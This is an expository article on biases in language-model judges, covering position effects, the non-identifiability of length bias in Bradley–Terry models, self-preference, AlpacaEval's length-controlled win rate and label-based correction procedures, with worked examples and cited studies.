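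Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, separated the effect of a result's rank from the effect of the result itself by deliberately moving results. In their model, the chance of a click is the chance $p_r$ that the user looks at rank $r$, multiplied by the chance that a user who sees the result clicks on it. The second factor stays the same when the result moves. For seven days, on a search engine for scientific articles, they swapped the top result with one at a random rank from 1 to 21. Dividing the old top result's click rate at rank $r$ by its click rate at rank 1 cancels the second factor and leaves $p_r/p_1$. The lowest estimate was about 0.12, so users were roughly an eighth as likely to look at that rank as at the top.

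Swapping the results shown to users gives some of them a worse ranking. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) avoids this by using records from several ranking programs, which may put the same result in different places, but it needs further assumptions. With a language-model judge, a swap takes only one more query. Published results often come from a single order, though, so *JEV versus LLMs* could not compare its position effects with those of earlier models.

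### Order effects with only one answer

Scoring answers one at a time removes any effect of their order, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores may still affect the judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six judges descriptions of the scores 1 to 5 in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time.

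When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and relevance, moving a criterion to a different place in the list also changed its average score, by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

These effects can change which answer wins. Averaging over the ten orders of the score list gave a different top answer from the usual order on 15–41% of questions, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because a judge that reads the same order repeatedly gives mostly whole-number scores, while an average over different orders can be a fraction. Averaging over several orders brought some judges closer to human ratings, mainly those with strong position bias. Three orders gave about 70% of the improvement that ten did, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

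### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

In *PRIMEAPE*, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average position score of 0.00 and kept 87% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Yet it agreed with the human label, which could be either answer or a tie, only 61% of the time. Always giving the most common human label would have agreed 66% of the time. Although the labels were later reviewed, each came from a single annotator, so some disagreements may be human mistakes.

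Swapping the order of two answers cannot reveal a bias that depends on the answers themselves rather than their positions. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pick the same one in both orders, and so would a judge that always picked its own answer, so neither would show any position bias.

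## Why comparisons alone cannot separate length from quality

Since an order swap cannot measure length bias, an obvious alternative is to give length its own term in the Bradley–Terry model, next to the position bonus $k$, and let the verdicts determine its size. Xu and colleagues examined a model of this kind. When answer $a$ comes first and answer $b$ second, the log-odds that the judge picks $a$ are

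$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + c\,(x_a - x_b) + k$$

The $\theta$s are the answers' quality scores and the $x$s are their lengths. The length bonus $c$ is what an answer gains in log-odds for each unit of length, whatever its content. A positive $c$ means the judge has a length bias. If $c$ is zero, the judge rewards a long answer only for its quality. Length could be a word count, but in most of the experiments $x$ was 1 for answers with elaborate, empty clauses added to each statement and 0 for terse ones.

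For position, two orders gave two equations, and adding them isolated $k$. No set of comparisons does the same for $c$.

### Different length bonuses, identical verdicts

Suppose that some set of quality scores, together with some $c$ and $k$, describes a judge's verdicts perfectly. Now choose any number $d$. Add $d$ times its length to each answer's quality score, and subtract $d$ from $c$. The quality gap becomes

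$$(\theta_a + d\,x_a) - (\theta_b + d\,x_b) = (\theta_a - \theta_b) + d\,(x_a - x_b)$$

and the length term becomes

$$(c - d)(x_a - x_b) = c\,(x_a - x_b) - d\,(x_a - x_b)$$

In the sum, $d\,(x_a - x_b)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the log-odds stay the same for every pair in either order. Since $d$ can be any number, every value of $c$ fits the verdicts equally well as long as the quality scores shift to match. The verdicts determine only the apparent quality of each answer, $\theta_i + c\,x_i$, up to a constant added to all of them.

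Take three answers, P, Q and R, with apparent qualities of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2. P and R are long and Q is short.

| Answer | Length $x$ | Apparent quality | Quality if $c = 0$ | Quality if $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| R | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

P is the best answer if the judge has no length bias, and Q is the best if the judge adds 1 for length, but both accounts predict the same verdicts. Without the position bonus, which is the same in both, the log-odds that P beats Q are $1.5 - 1.0 = 0.5$ in the first account and $0.5 - 1.0 + 1 = 0.5$ in the second, so P has a 62% chance of beating Q in each. In both accounts, P beats R 79% of the time and Q beats R 69% of the time.

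P and R are equally long, so P stays 1.3 ahead of R whatever the value of $c$. Q is the best answer if $c$ is above 0.5, second if $c$ is between −0.8 and 0.5, and last if $c$ is below −0.8, which requires a judge that penalises length. Comparisons can therefore rank answers of equal length, but to rank a long answer against a short one, a researcher needs to know $c$ from another source.

### Why order escapes the problem

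The same adjustment fails for position. To offset a change in $k$, the quality scores would have to favor whichever answer comes first, but raising P's score helps P whether it comes first or second.

To check whether comparisons can separate length from quality, statisticians write the model as a table with one row for each comparison and one column for each unknown. Each answer's column contains 1 if the answer comes first, −1 if it comes second and 0 if it is absent. The length column contains the first answer's length minus the second's. The order column is always 1, because every comparison has a first answer.

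| Comparison | P | Q | R | Length | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q, then P | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| P, then R | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| R, then P | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q, then R | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| R, then Q | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P and R are the two long answers, so in every row the length entry equals the P entry plus the R entry. The length column therefore adds no information to the answer columns, and the model can't separate the effect of length from the effects of the answers. If length were recorded in word counts instead of ones and zeros, its column would still be a sum of the answer columns, each multiplied by that answer's word count.

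No combination of the answer columns produces the order column. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of every answer's entry, so any combination of those entries also changes sign, while the order entry stays at 1. This argument requires the judge to see the pair in both orders. If the judge compared only P and Q, always with P first, the order column would be identical to P's column.

For sets of 30 answers, the model has 32 unknowns: 30 quality scores, $c$ and $k$. Xu and colleagues found that only 30 of the 32 columns, one for each unknown, are independent. One is lost because adding a constant to every score changes nothing, which is harmless. The other is lost because of length.

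*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction for paired comparisons in general. It separates "static" features, which belong to an item and never change, from "dynamic" ones, which vary between comparisons, such as home advantage or position in a list of search results. An item's score can absorb the effect of any static feature, so identifying that effect requires an additional constraint. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* likewise requires each added feature to contribute a column that the other columns cannot reproduce.

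*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a statistics package, handles the two kinds of feature differently in its examples. For seven baseball teams, it estimates a free strength for each team and a home advantage, which multiplies the odds of winning by 1.35. For fights between flat lizards, it relates fighting ability to body length, but it drops the free strengths and models each lizard's ability as a multiple of its length plus a random error. That is reasonable for lizards, since size may be part of what makes a lizard strong and there is no need to subtract it. With judges, researchers want to remove the part of the length effect that isn't quality, and the lizard model does not separate that part from the rest.

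Xu and colleagues write that their result contains "no theorem that would surprise a psychometrician". Psychometrics, the statistics of mental tests, has a version of the problem with test questions in place of answers. If every question has its own free difficulty, the data cannot determine how much of that difficulty comes from a fixed feature of the question. One standard method, which *Mental Rotation Performance* uses, replaces the free difficulties with a weighted sum of the questions' features. Economists meet the same problem when they follow people over time. In the tutoring example, a school that gave every pupil a free ability level could estimate the effect of a tutor who started in March, because the pupil has marks from before and after, but not the effect of the pupil's birthplace, which never changes. Xu and colleagues complain that people who correct language-model judges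 for length often report the length coefficient as if the verdicts had determined it.

### A test on real verdicts

The proof implies what will happen when someone fits the model to data. Suppose a judge compares P and Q 100 times and P wins 62. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability they give to the observed verdicts. Researchers compare likelihoods by their natural logarithms, in units called nats. A difference of one nat means that the verdicts are $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable under one set of values as under the other.

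With $c = 0$ and the quality scores from the table, P should win about 62% of the time, which fits the data. If a researcher raises $c$ to 1 without changing the quality scores, the predicted rate rises to 82% and the fit worsens by about 11 nats. This is not evidence against a length bonus of 1, because those quality scores were chosen for $c = 0$. If P's score is lowered from 1.5 to 0.5, the prediction returns to 62% and the fit is as good as before.

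A fair test therefore changes $c$, refits all the other unknowns and records how good the best fit is. Repeating this for a range of values gives the profile likelihood. If the data contain information about $c$, the profile has a peak. As *An easy and efficient approach for testing identifiability of parameters* (2017) explains, a flat profile means that refitting the other unknowns can fully compensate for any change in the one being tested.

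Xu and colleagues ran this test with four open-weight judges, the smaller Llama, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek models from their main study. They drew three sets of answers at each of four sizes (16, 30, 50 and 80), which gave 48 sets of verdicts across the four judges. In each set of verdicts, they moved $c$ from one unit below its estimate to one unit above. The best fit changed by 0.0000 nats in all 48.

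The profile stayed flat as the number of comparisons rose about 26-fold, from 240 in the smallest sets to 6,320 in the largest. This was almost certain, because the algebra holds for any verdicts from any judge. The experiment mainly confirms that the fitted model behaves like the one in the proof. An earlier version of the test, which did not refit the quality scores, had reportedly shown a large loss of fit where there was none.

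Collecting more comparisons will not separate the length bonus from quality. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, a paper on models in biology, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) distinguish unknowns that the model's structure leaves undetermined from unknowns that the measurements so far are too few or too noisy to pin down. More measurements help only with the second kind. A position bonus estimated from ten pairs is uncertain because there are too few measurements, so judging more pairs in both orders will reduce the uncertainty. The length bonus is undetermined because of the model's structure. Fitting software may still return a number for it, with a margin of error, if the researcher has supplied prior assumptions about likely values, but Wieland and colleagues warn that such assumptions can mask the problem.

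### Why counting wins settles on the wrong ranking

A researcher could leave $c$ out and simply rank the answers by how often they win. This amounts to ranking them by apparent quality. Xu and colleagues prove that when the judge has a length bonus of $c$ and the order is random, a model without a length term assigns each answer a score of $\theta_i + c\,x_i$. If answer $i$ is better than answer $j$, the ranking will still put $j$ on top whenever

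$$\theta_i - \theta_j < c\,(x_j - x_i)$$

that is, whenever $j$'s advantage in length bonus exceeds $i$'s advantage in quality.

In the example, suppose the judge does add 1 for length, so Q is the best answer. Over many comparisons, P still comes first, winning 70% of its contests, while Q wins 53% and R 26%. With ten comparisons of each pair, Q would finish ahead of P by luck about 14% of the time. With a hundred, that would happen well under 1% of the time, so collecting more verdicts makes the researcher more certain of the wrong conclusion that P is best.

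The experiment with answers about the Moon shows how much this can matter. Each answer contained six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, so the researchers knew which five of the 30 answers were best. They added the empty elaborations to half of the answers, chosen so that elaboration was almost uncorrelated with quality. When they ranked the answers using each model's verdicts and no length term, the top five included 50% of the five best answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 56% for GPT-4o-mini, 60% for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, 64% for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and 80% for DeepSeek-chat. More comparisons did not improve these rankings.

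Some of the errors may come from judges that cannot tell true statements from false ones. But these five judges also gave higher scores to more elaborate answers (correlations between 0.22 and 0.49), even though those answers were no better.

Seven of the fifteen judges, among them GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-pro and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five of the best answers without correction. This is consistent with the inequality. A judge with a small length bonus misplaces only answers that are close in quality, so it misplaces none of the best answers if they are far enough ahead. The researchers could check this only because they had written the answers themselves and counted the true statements. In a collection where the long answers are better, a judge with a large length bonus can produce the same wins as a judge that correctly favours them.

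### The same proof for a judge's own answers

The proof also works if $x$ is any other fixed property of an answer, such as its formatting or number of citations. Xu and colleagues mention that a marker for answers from the judge's own model family could replace length in their model.

Let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge wrote answer $i$ and 0 if it did not, and let $b$ be the judge's bonus for its own work. The log-odds are then

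$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + b\,(s_a - s_b) + k$$

All the predictions stay the same if we add $d$ to the quality of every answer the judge wrote and subtract $d$ from $b$. The earlier table still applies if P and R are the judge's own answers and Q is a rival's. Either the judge wrote the best answer and has no self-preference, or the rival wrote it and the judge adds 1 to its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out the practical danger that people may trust a biased judge because it is also a capable model.

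This version of the proof requires all the verdicts to come from one judge. An answer's length is the same for every judge, but an answer by Qwen is the judge's own only when Qwen is judging. With several judges, the same answer can therefore be the judge's own in some verdicts and not in others. This provides a way to measure self-preference, but not length bias, though it needs assumptions of its own.

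*Who Judges Matters*, which compares four model families, shows that a single judge's verdicts can mislead about same-family preference. For each judge separately, Awuni and colleagues subtracted its average support for the other families from its support for its own. Qwen's judge scored 0.160, which seemed to show a strong bias, and Yi's scored −0.004, which seemed to show none, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, this measure of bias had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers. The researchers show algebraically that the difference for each judge is proportional to the average strength of its family's answers plus the extra support it gives them, and one judge's verdicts are not enough to separate the two.

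### What the proof assumes

The proof requires every answer to have its own unrestricted quality score, so that the scores can absorb any change in $c$. It also requires the length effect to be a difference between two fixed numbers, one for each answer. Word counts, their logarithms and most other measures of length meet this condition. For example, the proof does not cover a bonus that levels off as the gap in length grows, if there are at least three different lengths. A model with such a bonus can estimate $c$ from verdicts alone, but the estimate depends on the curve the researcher chose.

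Researchers can also restrict the quality scores, either by writing the same content at two lengths and giving both versions one shared score, or by imposing a rule on the scores as a whole. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) studies a model with free scores and fixed features, which has too many unknowns, and makes it identifiable by requiring that the free scores have no correlation with the features. For P, Q and R, this rule means that the long answers must be exactly as good on average as the short one. The long ones have an average apparent quality of 0.85 and the short one has 1.0, so $c$ has to be −0.15, and the judge appears to have a slight bias against length. That value comes from the rule. This hardly matters in many rankings, because people want the total score, which the rule does not affect. But to correct a judge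 for length bias, they need to know quality and the effect of length separately.

A common restriction is to give each model one quality score instead of scoring every answer. Because each model's answers vary in length, the length column is then no longer a combination of the model columns, and the length coefficient can be estimated. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) apply this restriction to MT-Bench verdicts in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. They estimate a coefficient of 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268, and conclude that the judge prefers longer answers whatever their quality. But the restriction treats all of a model's answers as equally good. If a model's longer answers tend to be its better ones, perhaps because it explains more when it knows more, the coefficient includes that difference in quality as if it were bias.

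For authorship, even this restriction doesn't help when there is only one judge. Whether an answer comes from the judge's own family depends only on which model wrote it, so the model scores can absorb the marker just as the answer scores did. Katoch and colleagues still report a same-family coefficient of 0.411 for GPT-4, without an interval. If GPT-4 gave all the pairwise verdicts, as their description suggests, those verdicts cannot have determined this figure. It would have to come from the other parts of their model, which are GPT-4's scores for single answers and a penalty that pulls the estimates toward zero. It is also puzzling that the scores of the models in GPT-4's family went up with all the corrections together, because removing a bonus for that family should lower them, other things being equal.

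## Correcting for length by regression, priors or trusted labels

The best-known length correction for judges, used in AlpacaEval, restricts the quality scores to one per model instead of one per answer, as the MT-Bench model of Katoch and colleagues does. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 typical user requests. For each request, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

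AlpacaEval's creators did not correct for length at first, because human raters seemed to favour longer answers too. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could raise their win rates considerably by giving longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked what win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

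### One score per model

When model $m$ and the baseline $b$ both answer prompt $j$, the log-odds that the judge prefers $m$'s answer are

$$(\theta_m - \theta_b) + c_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_j$$

The $\theta$s are the two models' quality scores, which stay the same for every prompt. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $c_m$ is the model's maximum length bonus. The tanh curve makes extra length count less and less. An answer gets 0.76 of the maximum bonus if it is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 0.96 if it is two standard deviations longer. $\gamma_j$ measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and the $\psi$s allow difficulty to affect some models more than others. To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the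 length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

With 120 models, this regression estimates 1,165 unknowns (three for each model and one for each prompt) from 96,600 verdicts. A free quality score for every answer would add about as many unknowns as there are verdicts, and those scores could account for any effect of length. The regression avoids this by assuming that a model's quality relative to the baseline varies between prompts only through $\gamma_j$. If a model does better on the prompts where it writes more, and prompt difficulty does not explain why, the regression attributes the improvement to length.

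Suppose all the prompts are equally difficult, and a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half of them and one standard deviation longer on the rest. The model wins 50% of the comparisons at equal length and 73% of those where its answers are longer. Its raw win rate is 61.5%, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%, because the regression attributes the whole difference to length. That is correct if the judge simply favors long answers. But the model may write more where it has more useful information to give, which is the same problem as with Katoch and colleagues' coefficient. In that case 61.5% would be the fairer figure, and the verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right.

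Setting the length term to zero also removes any credit that a longer answer deserves. Even when the regression is right, therefore, the length-controlled win rate estimates how a model would do at equal length, not how biased the judge is. Dubois and colleagues list wanting to compare answers at equal length as one of their simplifying assumptions.

To test whether the correction made scores harder to manipulate, they told several models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows each model's win rate, in per cent, with concise answers and then with detailed ones.

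| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The other three models' scores still varied by 6 to 12 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly in points, although it shrank relative to the model's higher corrected score. It is hard to say how much the scores should vary, because a model's concise answers may leave out something useful, and its score should then fall.

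### Too few short answers

A model's developer could exploit the regression by truncating most of the model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. Full-length answers then win and very short ones lose, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Adding a weak penalty on large values of $c_m$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% and hardly affected models whose answers had not been manipulated.

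Very wordy models cause the opposite problem. If all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the tanh is close to 1 on every prompt, and the length term is effectively a constant, $c_m$, added to the model's quality score. The verdicts determine only the sum of $c_m$ and the quality score. The penalty keeps $c_m$ small, so most of the sum ends up in the quality score and the model keeps most of what it gained from length.

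D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, raised this objection and suspected that it had affected one of their own results. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways. One of the resulting models wrote answers that were 1,883 characters longer on average, which would make them nearly twice as long as the baseline's. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7.0 points, but it gained at most 2.5 points on the version they used most of MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. Another of their models gained up to 7.7 points on that test but only 5.1 on AlpacaEval. The two benchmarks measure different things, so this is only suggestive. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose asking such models for some shorter answers, so that the regression has answers of different lengths to compare.

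Length instructions can still change the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey word limits. Changing only the limit moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. With the best limit, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a stronger commercial model at the time. Some of the six-point difference may reflect real differences in usefulness between shorter and longer answers, but a developer could gain those points without improving the model.

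Researchers still use the method. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, reports length-controlled win rates, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a similar correction built into another benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) says that the length-controlled rate "removes the length bias", but this is true only if the regression's assumption holds.

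The choice of correction can also affect a conclusion. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used up to four judges to check 15 expectations about which of two models should win. The judges disagreed on one expectation, but one of two length adjustments removed the disagreement.

### Why agreement with human rankings is not enough

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for the correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Models with short answers benefited most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. The rise in correlation could still be due to chance,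 since a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07.

Even if the improvement in rank correlation were certain, it would not show that the regression had estimated length bias correctly, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. If a wordy model leads a terse one by 1.0 in log-odds, subtracting 0.2 for length and subtracting 0.8 both leave it ahead, so both corrections agree equally well with a human ranking that puts it first. The correction may also improve the order for a reason other than length bias. For instance, developers who train models to please judges may produce models that are both wordy and overrated, and a length penalty would lower those models' scores even if the judges had overrated them for something other than length.

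Length also affects the human ranking. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model behind the Arena's leaderboard. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had a larger effect than any formatting feature. A judge that shared the voters' preference for long answers would agree with the uncorrected Arena ranking better than a judge without that preference.

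Correcting the Arena's ranking first doesn't solve the problem, because that correction also assumes one score per model. Li and colleagues warn that length and quality may rise together for reasons their model omits. On a reasoning problem, for example, a written-out explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The Arena's *sentiment control*, a later extension that adjusts for the emotional tone of answers, comes with the same warning.

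Human verdicts on the same pairs of answers are more useful than a human ranking of models. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) took researchers' verdicts on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions and had four language-model judges compare the same pairs in both orders. They fitted similar regressions to the human verdicts and to each judge's verdicts, including terms for the models that wrote the answers, length, citations and how much unique content each answer had. An extra standard deviation of length lowered an answer's chance of winning with the humans by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge, showed almost no preference.

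If the regression omits some aspect of quality that longer answers tend to have, the omission affects the length coefficients for both the humans and the judge. The effect cancels in the difference between the two coefficients only if the humans and the judge give that aspect the same weight. Assuming equal weights is weaker than assuming that the regression omits no aspect of quality related to length.

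A length coefficient can also look very different from one study to another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) applied a single measure of length bias to 21 judges on MT-Bench, and the highest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers concluded that length bias had become much less of a practical concern, but warned against applying this to other tasks and instructions. In *PRIMEAPE*, however, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers clearly more than human raters did. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different scales and tasks, but the low value on MT-Bench is not enough to show that GPT-4o-mini is free of length bias.

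### Assuming that quality and length are unrelated

Xu and colleagues keep a free quality score for every answer. The verdicts then fit every value of the length bonus $c$ equally well, so the researchers add a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the verdicts. Theirs treats quality scores and length bonuses near zero as the most plausible, and it contains no link between an answer's quality and its length. Write $\phi_i = \theta_i + c\,x_i$ for the apparent quality of answer $i$, which the verdicts do determine. The estimated bonus is then

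$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior pulls quality scores toward zero, and $\tau$ sets how large a length bonus is plausible under it. The estimate is the covariance of apparent quality with length, divided by the variance of length and pulled toward zero. With Xu and colleagues' usual settings, the pull is little more than 1%, so the estimate is almost exactly the slope of a straight line fitted to apparent quality against length. Using this prior means counting that whole slope as bias.

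For answers P, Q and R from the earlier example, the same settings give a $\hat{c}$ of −0.13. This is close to the −0.15 from Fan and colleagues' rule, which makes nearly the same assumption. If the judge adds 1 for length, the estimate has the wrong sign, because the long answers are then much worse than the short one, contrary to the prior.

The prior worked much better on the sets of answers about the Moon, where the researchers had made elaboration almost unrelated to quality. For the five judges that most clearly preferred elaboration, the table shows how many of the five best answers reached the top five.

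| Judge | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |

The gain is statistically significant for Llama and Qwen individually. The other three judges evaluated too few sets of answers for a significant result to be possible. A simpler method, which removes the linear effect of length from the final scores, did equally well on average, which is unsurprising because it makes the same assumption. Taking a majority vote over both answer orders did not help, because it leaves the preference for elaboration in place.

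The correction can also make results worse when the judge has little length bias. The share fell from 93% to 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, and from 86% to 79% in a simulation with a completely unbiased judge.

### When quality and length go together

The damage is larger when longer answers really are better. The covariance of apparent quality with length has two parts, one from the bonus and one from real quality. Ignoring the slight pull toward zero,

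$$\hat{c} \approx c + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta, x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The last term is how much real quality rises with each unit of length, and the correction wrongly subtracts it. Suppose the judge adds a bonus of 1 per unit of length and real quality rises by 0.4. The estimate is then 1.4, so the corrected scores penalise long answers by 0.4 per unit, a smaller error than the original bonus of 1. If quality rises by 1.5 instead, the penalty is 1.5 and the correction makes the scores less accurate.

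Xu and colleagues simulated judges and gradually increased the correlation between quality and length to find where the correction starts to make scores worse. The benefit fell steadily and then reversed, at a correlation of about 0.5 in their standard simulation and between 0.22 and 0.60 across all the settings. The reversal came at 0.22 when the true length bonus was 0.5, and at 0.60 when it was 3. A strongly biased judge has more bias to remove, so its scores can improve even if the correction also removes some real quality. The reversal point also depended on the number of answers, at 0.22 for 15 answers and 0.52 for 60, but changing the prior's settings made little difference.

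Researchers cannot use any of these values to decide when to correct. A researcher who has only the judge's verdicts does not know the correlation between length and real quality. The reversal point also depends on the true size of the bonus, which is what the researcher wants to estimate.

A correction trained on human labels can help on some pairs and slightly hurt on others. Xu and colleagues trained a regression on LLMBar to predict the human choice from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and the differences in length and formatting, then tested it on held-out pairs. Agreement with the human labels rose from 58% to 86% on one subset with deliberately attractive wrong answers and from 63% to 80% on another. On the ordinary pairs, where the judge's preference for length matched the humans', agreement fell from 94% to 93%.

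In that subset, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, so a rule that always picked the shorter answer would be right about 87% of the time without using a judge. The 86% therefore shows that gold labels can reveal that longer answers in a collection tend to be worse, but not that the regression recovered the judge's opinion of the content. The same correction could fail on pairs collected differently.

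On SummEval, Xu and colleagues used the prior instead of labels. Across 20 articles, the judge's top-ranked summaries included 52% of those humans rated highest before the correction and 43% after it. Human raters tended to score longer summaries higher, but using the prior meant treating the whole link between apparent quality and length as bias. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the correction lowered the share of the best two answers found from 58% to 52%. That result is weaker evidence because the answers' quality was judged by GPT-4's ranking, which may also have had a length bias.

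The contrast between LLMBar and SummEval partly reflects the different correction methods. A regression fitted to gold labels can estimate whether longer answers are better, worse or neither. The prior doesn't use the labels, so it makes the same subtraction whether or not the link between score and length reflects quality. A regression fitted to SummEval's human ratings might have kept the credit for length, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

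### Using trusted labels to decide whether to correct

Fitting a correction to labels takes many of them, and LLMBar has 419 labelled pairs. Xu and colleagues propose using a smaller number only to decide whether to apply the prior's correction at all:

1. Choose some pairs at random from the collection and get a trusted verdict on each, from people or from a stronger judge.
2. Rank all the answers from the cheap judge's verdicts twice, with and without the length correction.
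3. Count how many of the trusted verdicts each ranking agrees with.
4. Use the corrected ranking only if it agrees at least as often as the uncorrected one.

With very few labels, the two rankings would often tie, and the rule as stated would then apply the correction. The correction was applied at low rates in the experiments, which suggests that the rule used in practice was stricter. Anyone who adopts the procedure should decide in advance how to handle ties.

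The researchers tested the procedure with five judges on 60 sets of answers, drawing new labels 100 times for each set, which gave 6,000 decisions for each number of labels. With five labels, the procedure wrongly applied the correction twice, in two different sets. With ten or more, it never did. Because draws from the same set are not independent, the zero-error result counts as 60 sets rather than 6,000 decisions. The 95% upper bound on the share of sets with errors is therefore 6%.

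The procedure is so cautious that it often leaves out a correction that would have helped:

| Trusted labels | Correction applied where it would help | Best five answers found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | 74% |

The last column would be 61% without any correction and 85% with the correction always applied, so 40 labels capture a little over 60% of the possible gain. Thirty answers form 435 pairs, and 40 labels cover about 9% of them. Xu and colleagues estimate that labels from a strong judge would cost about $0.14 at July 2026 prices, ten times what they paid for the cheap judge's verdicts. If one decision serves 100 similar sets of answers, the labels add about 10% to the cost of each set. Human labels would cost more.

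Reusing a decision assumes that length and quality are related in the same way in every set. For example, a team that checked its judge on short factual questions would need new labels before using it on requests for detailed explanations. The labels must also be free of length bias. If the stronger judge is also biased towards long answers, its verdicts will favour the uncorrected ranking, and the procedure will leave the bias in place.

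## Changing the length of an answer while trying to keep its quality

Researchers use regressions, priors and labels to try to remove the effect of length from verdicts on existing answers. They can test that effect more directly by changing an answer's length and checking whether the verdict changes, as they do with order. But swapping the order of answers leaves their wording unchanged, while lengthening an answer means adding words, which may supply a missing fact, bury the main point or make the answer sound more authoritative.

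Suppose an editor lengthens an answer and a judge compares the two versions in both orders, so that the position bonus cancels. The log-odds that the judge picks the longer version are then

$$\Delta\theta + c + t$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in real quality, $c$ is the length bonus, and $t$ is the judge's response to any other surface change, such as a more formal tone or neater formatting. If the longer version wins 73% of the comparisons, the three terms add up to about 1. The edit caused the preference, since nothing else differed, but we cannot tell from the verdicts how much each term contributed.

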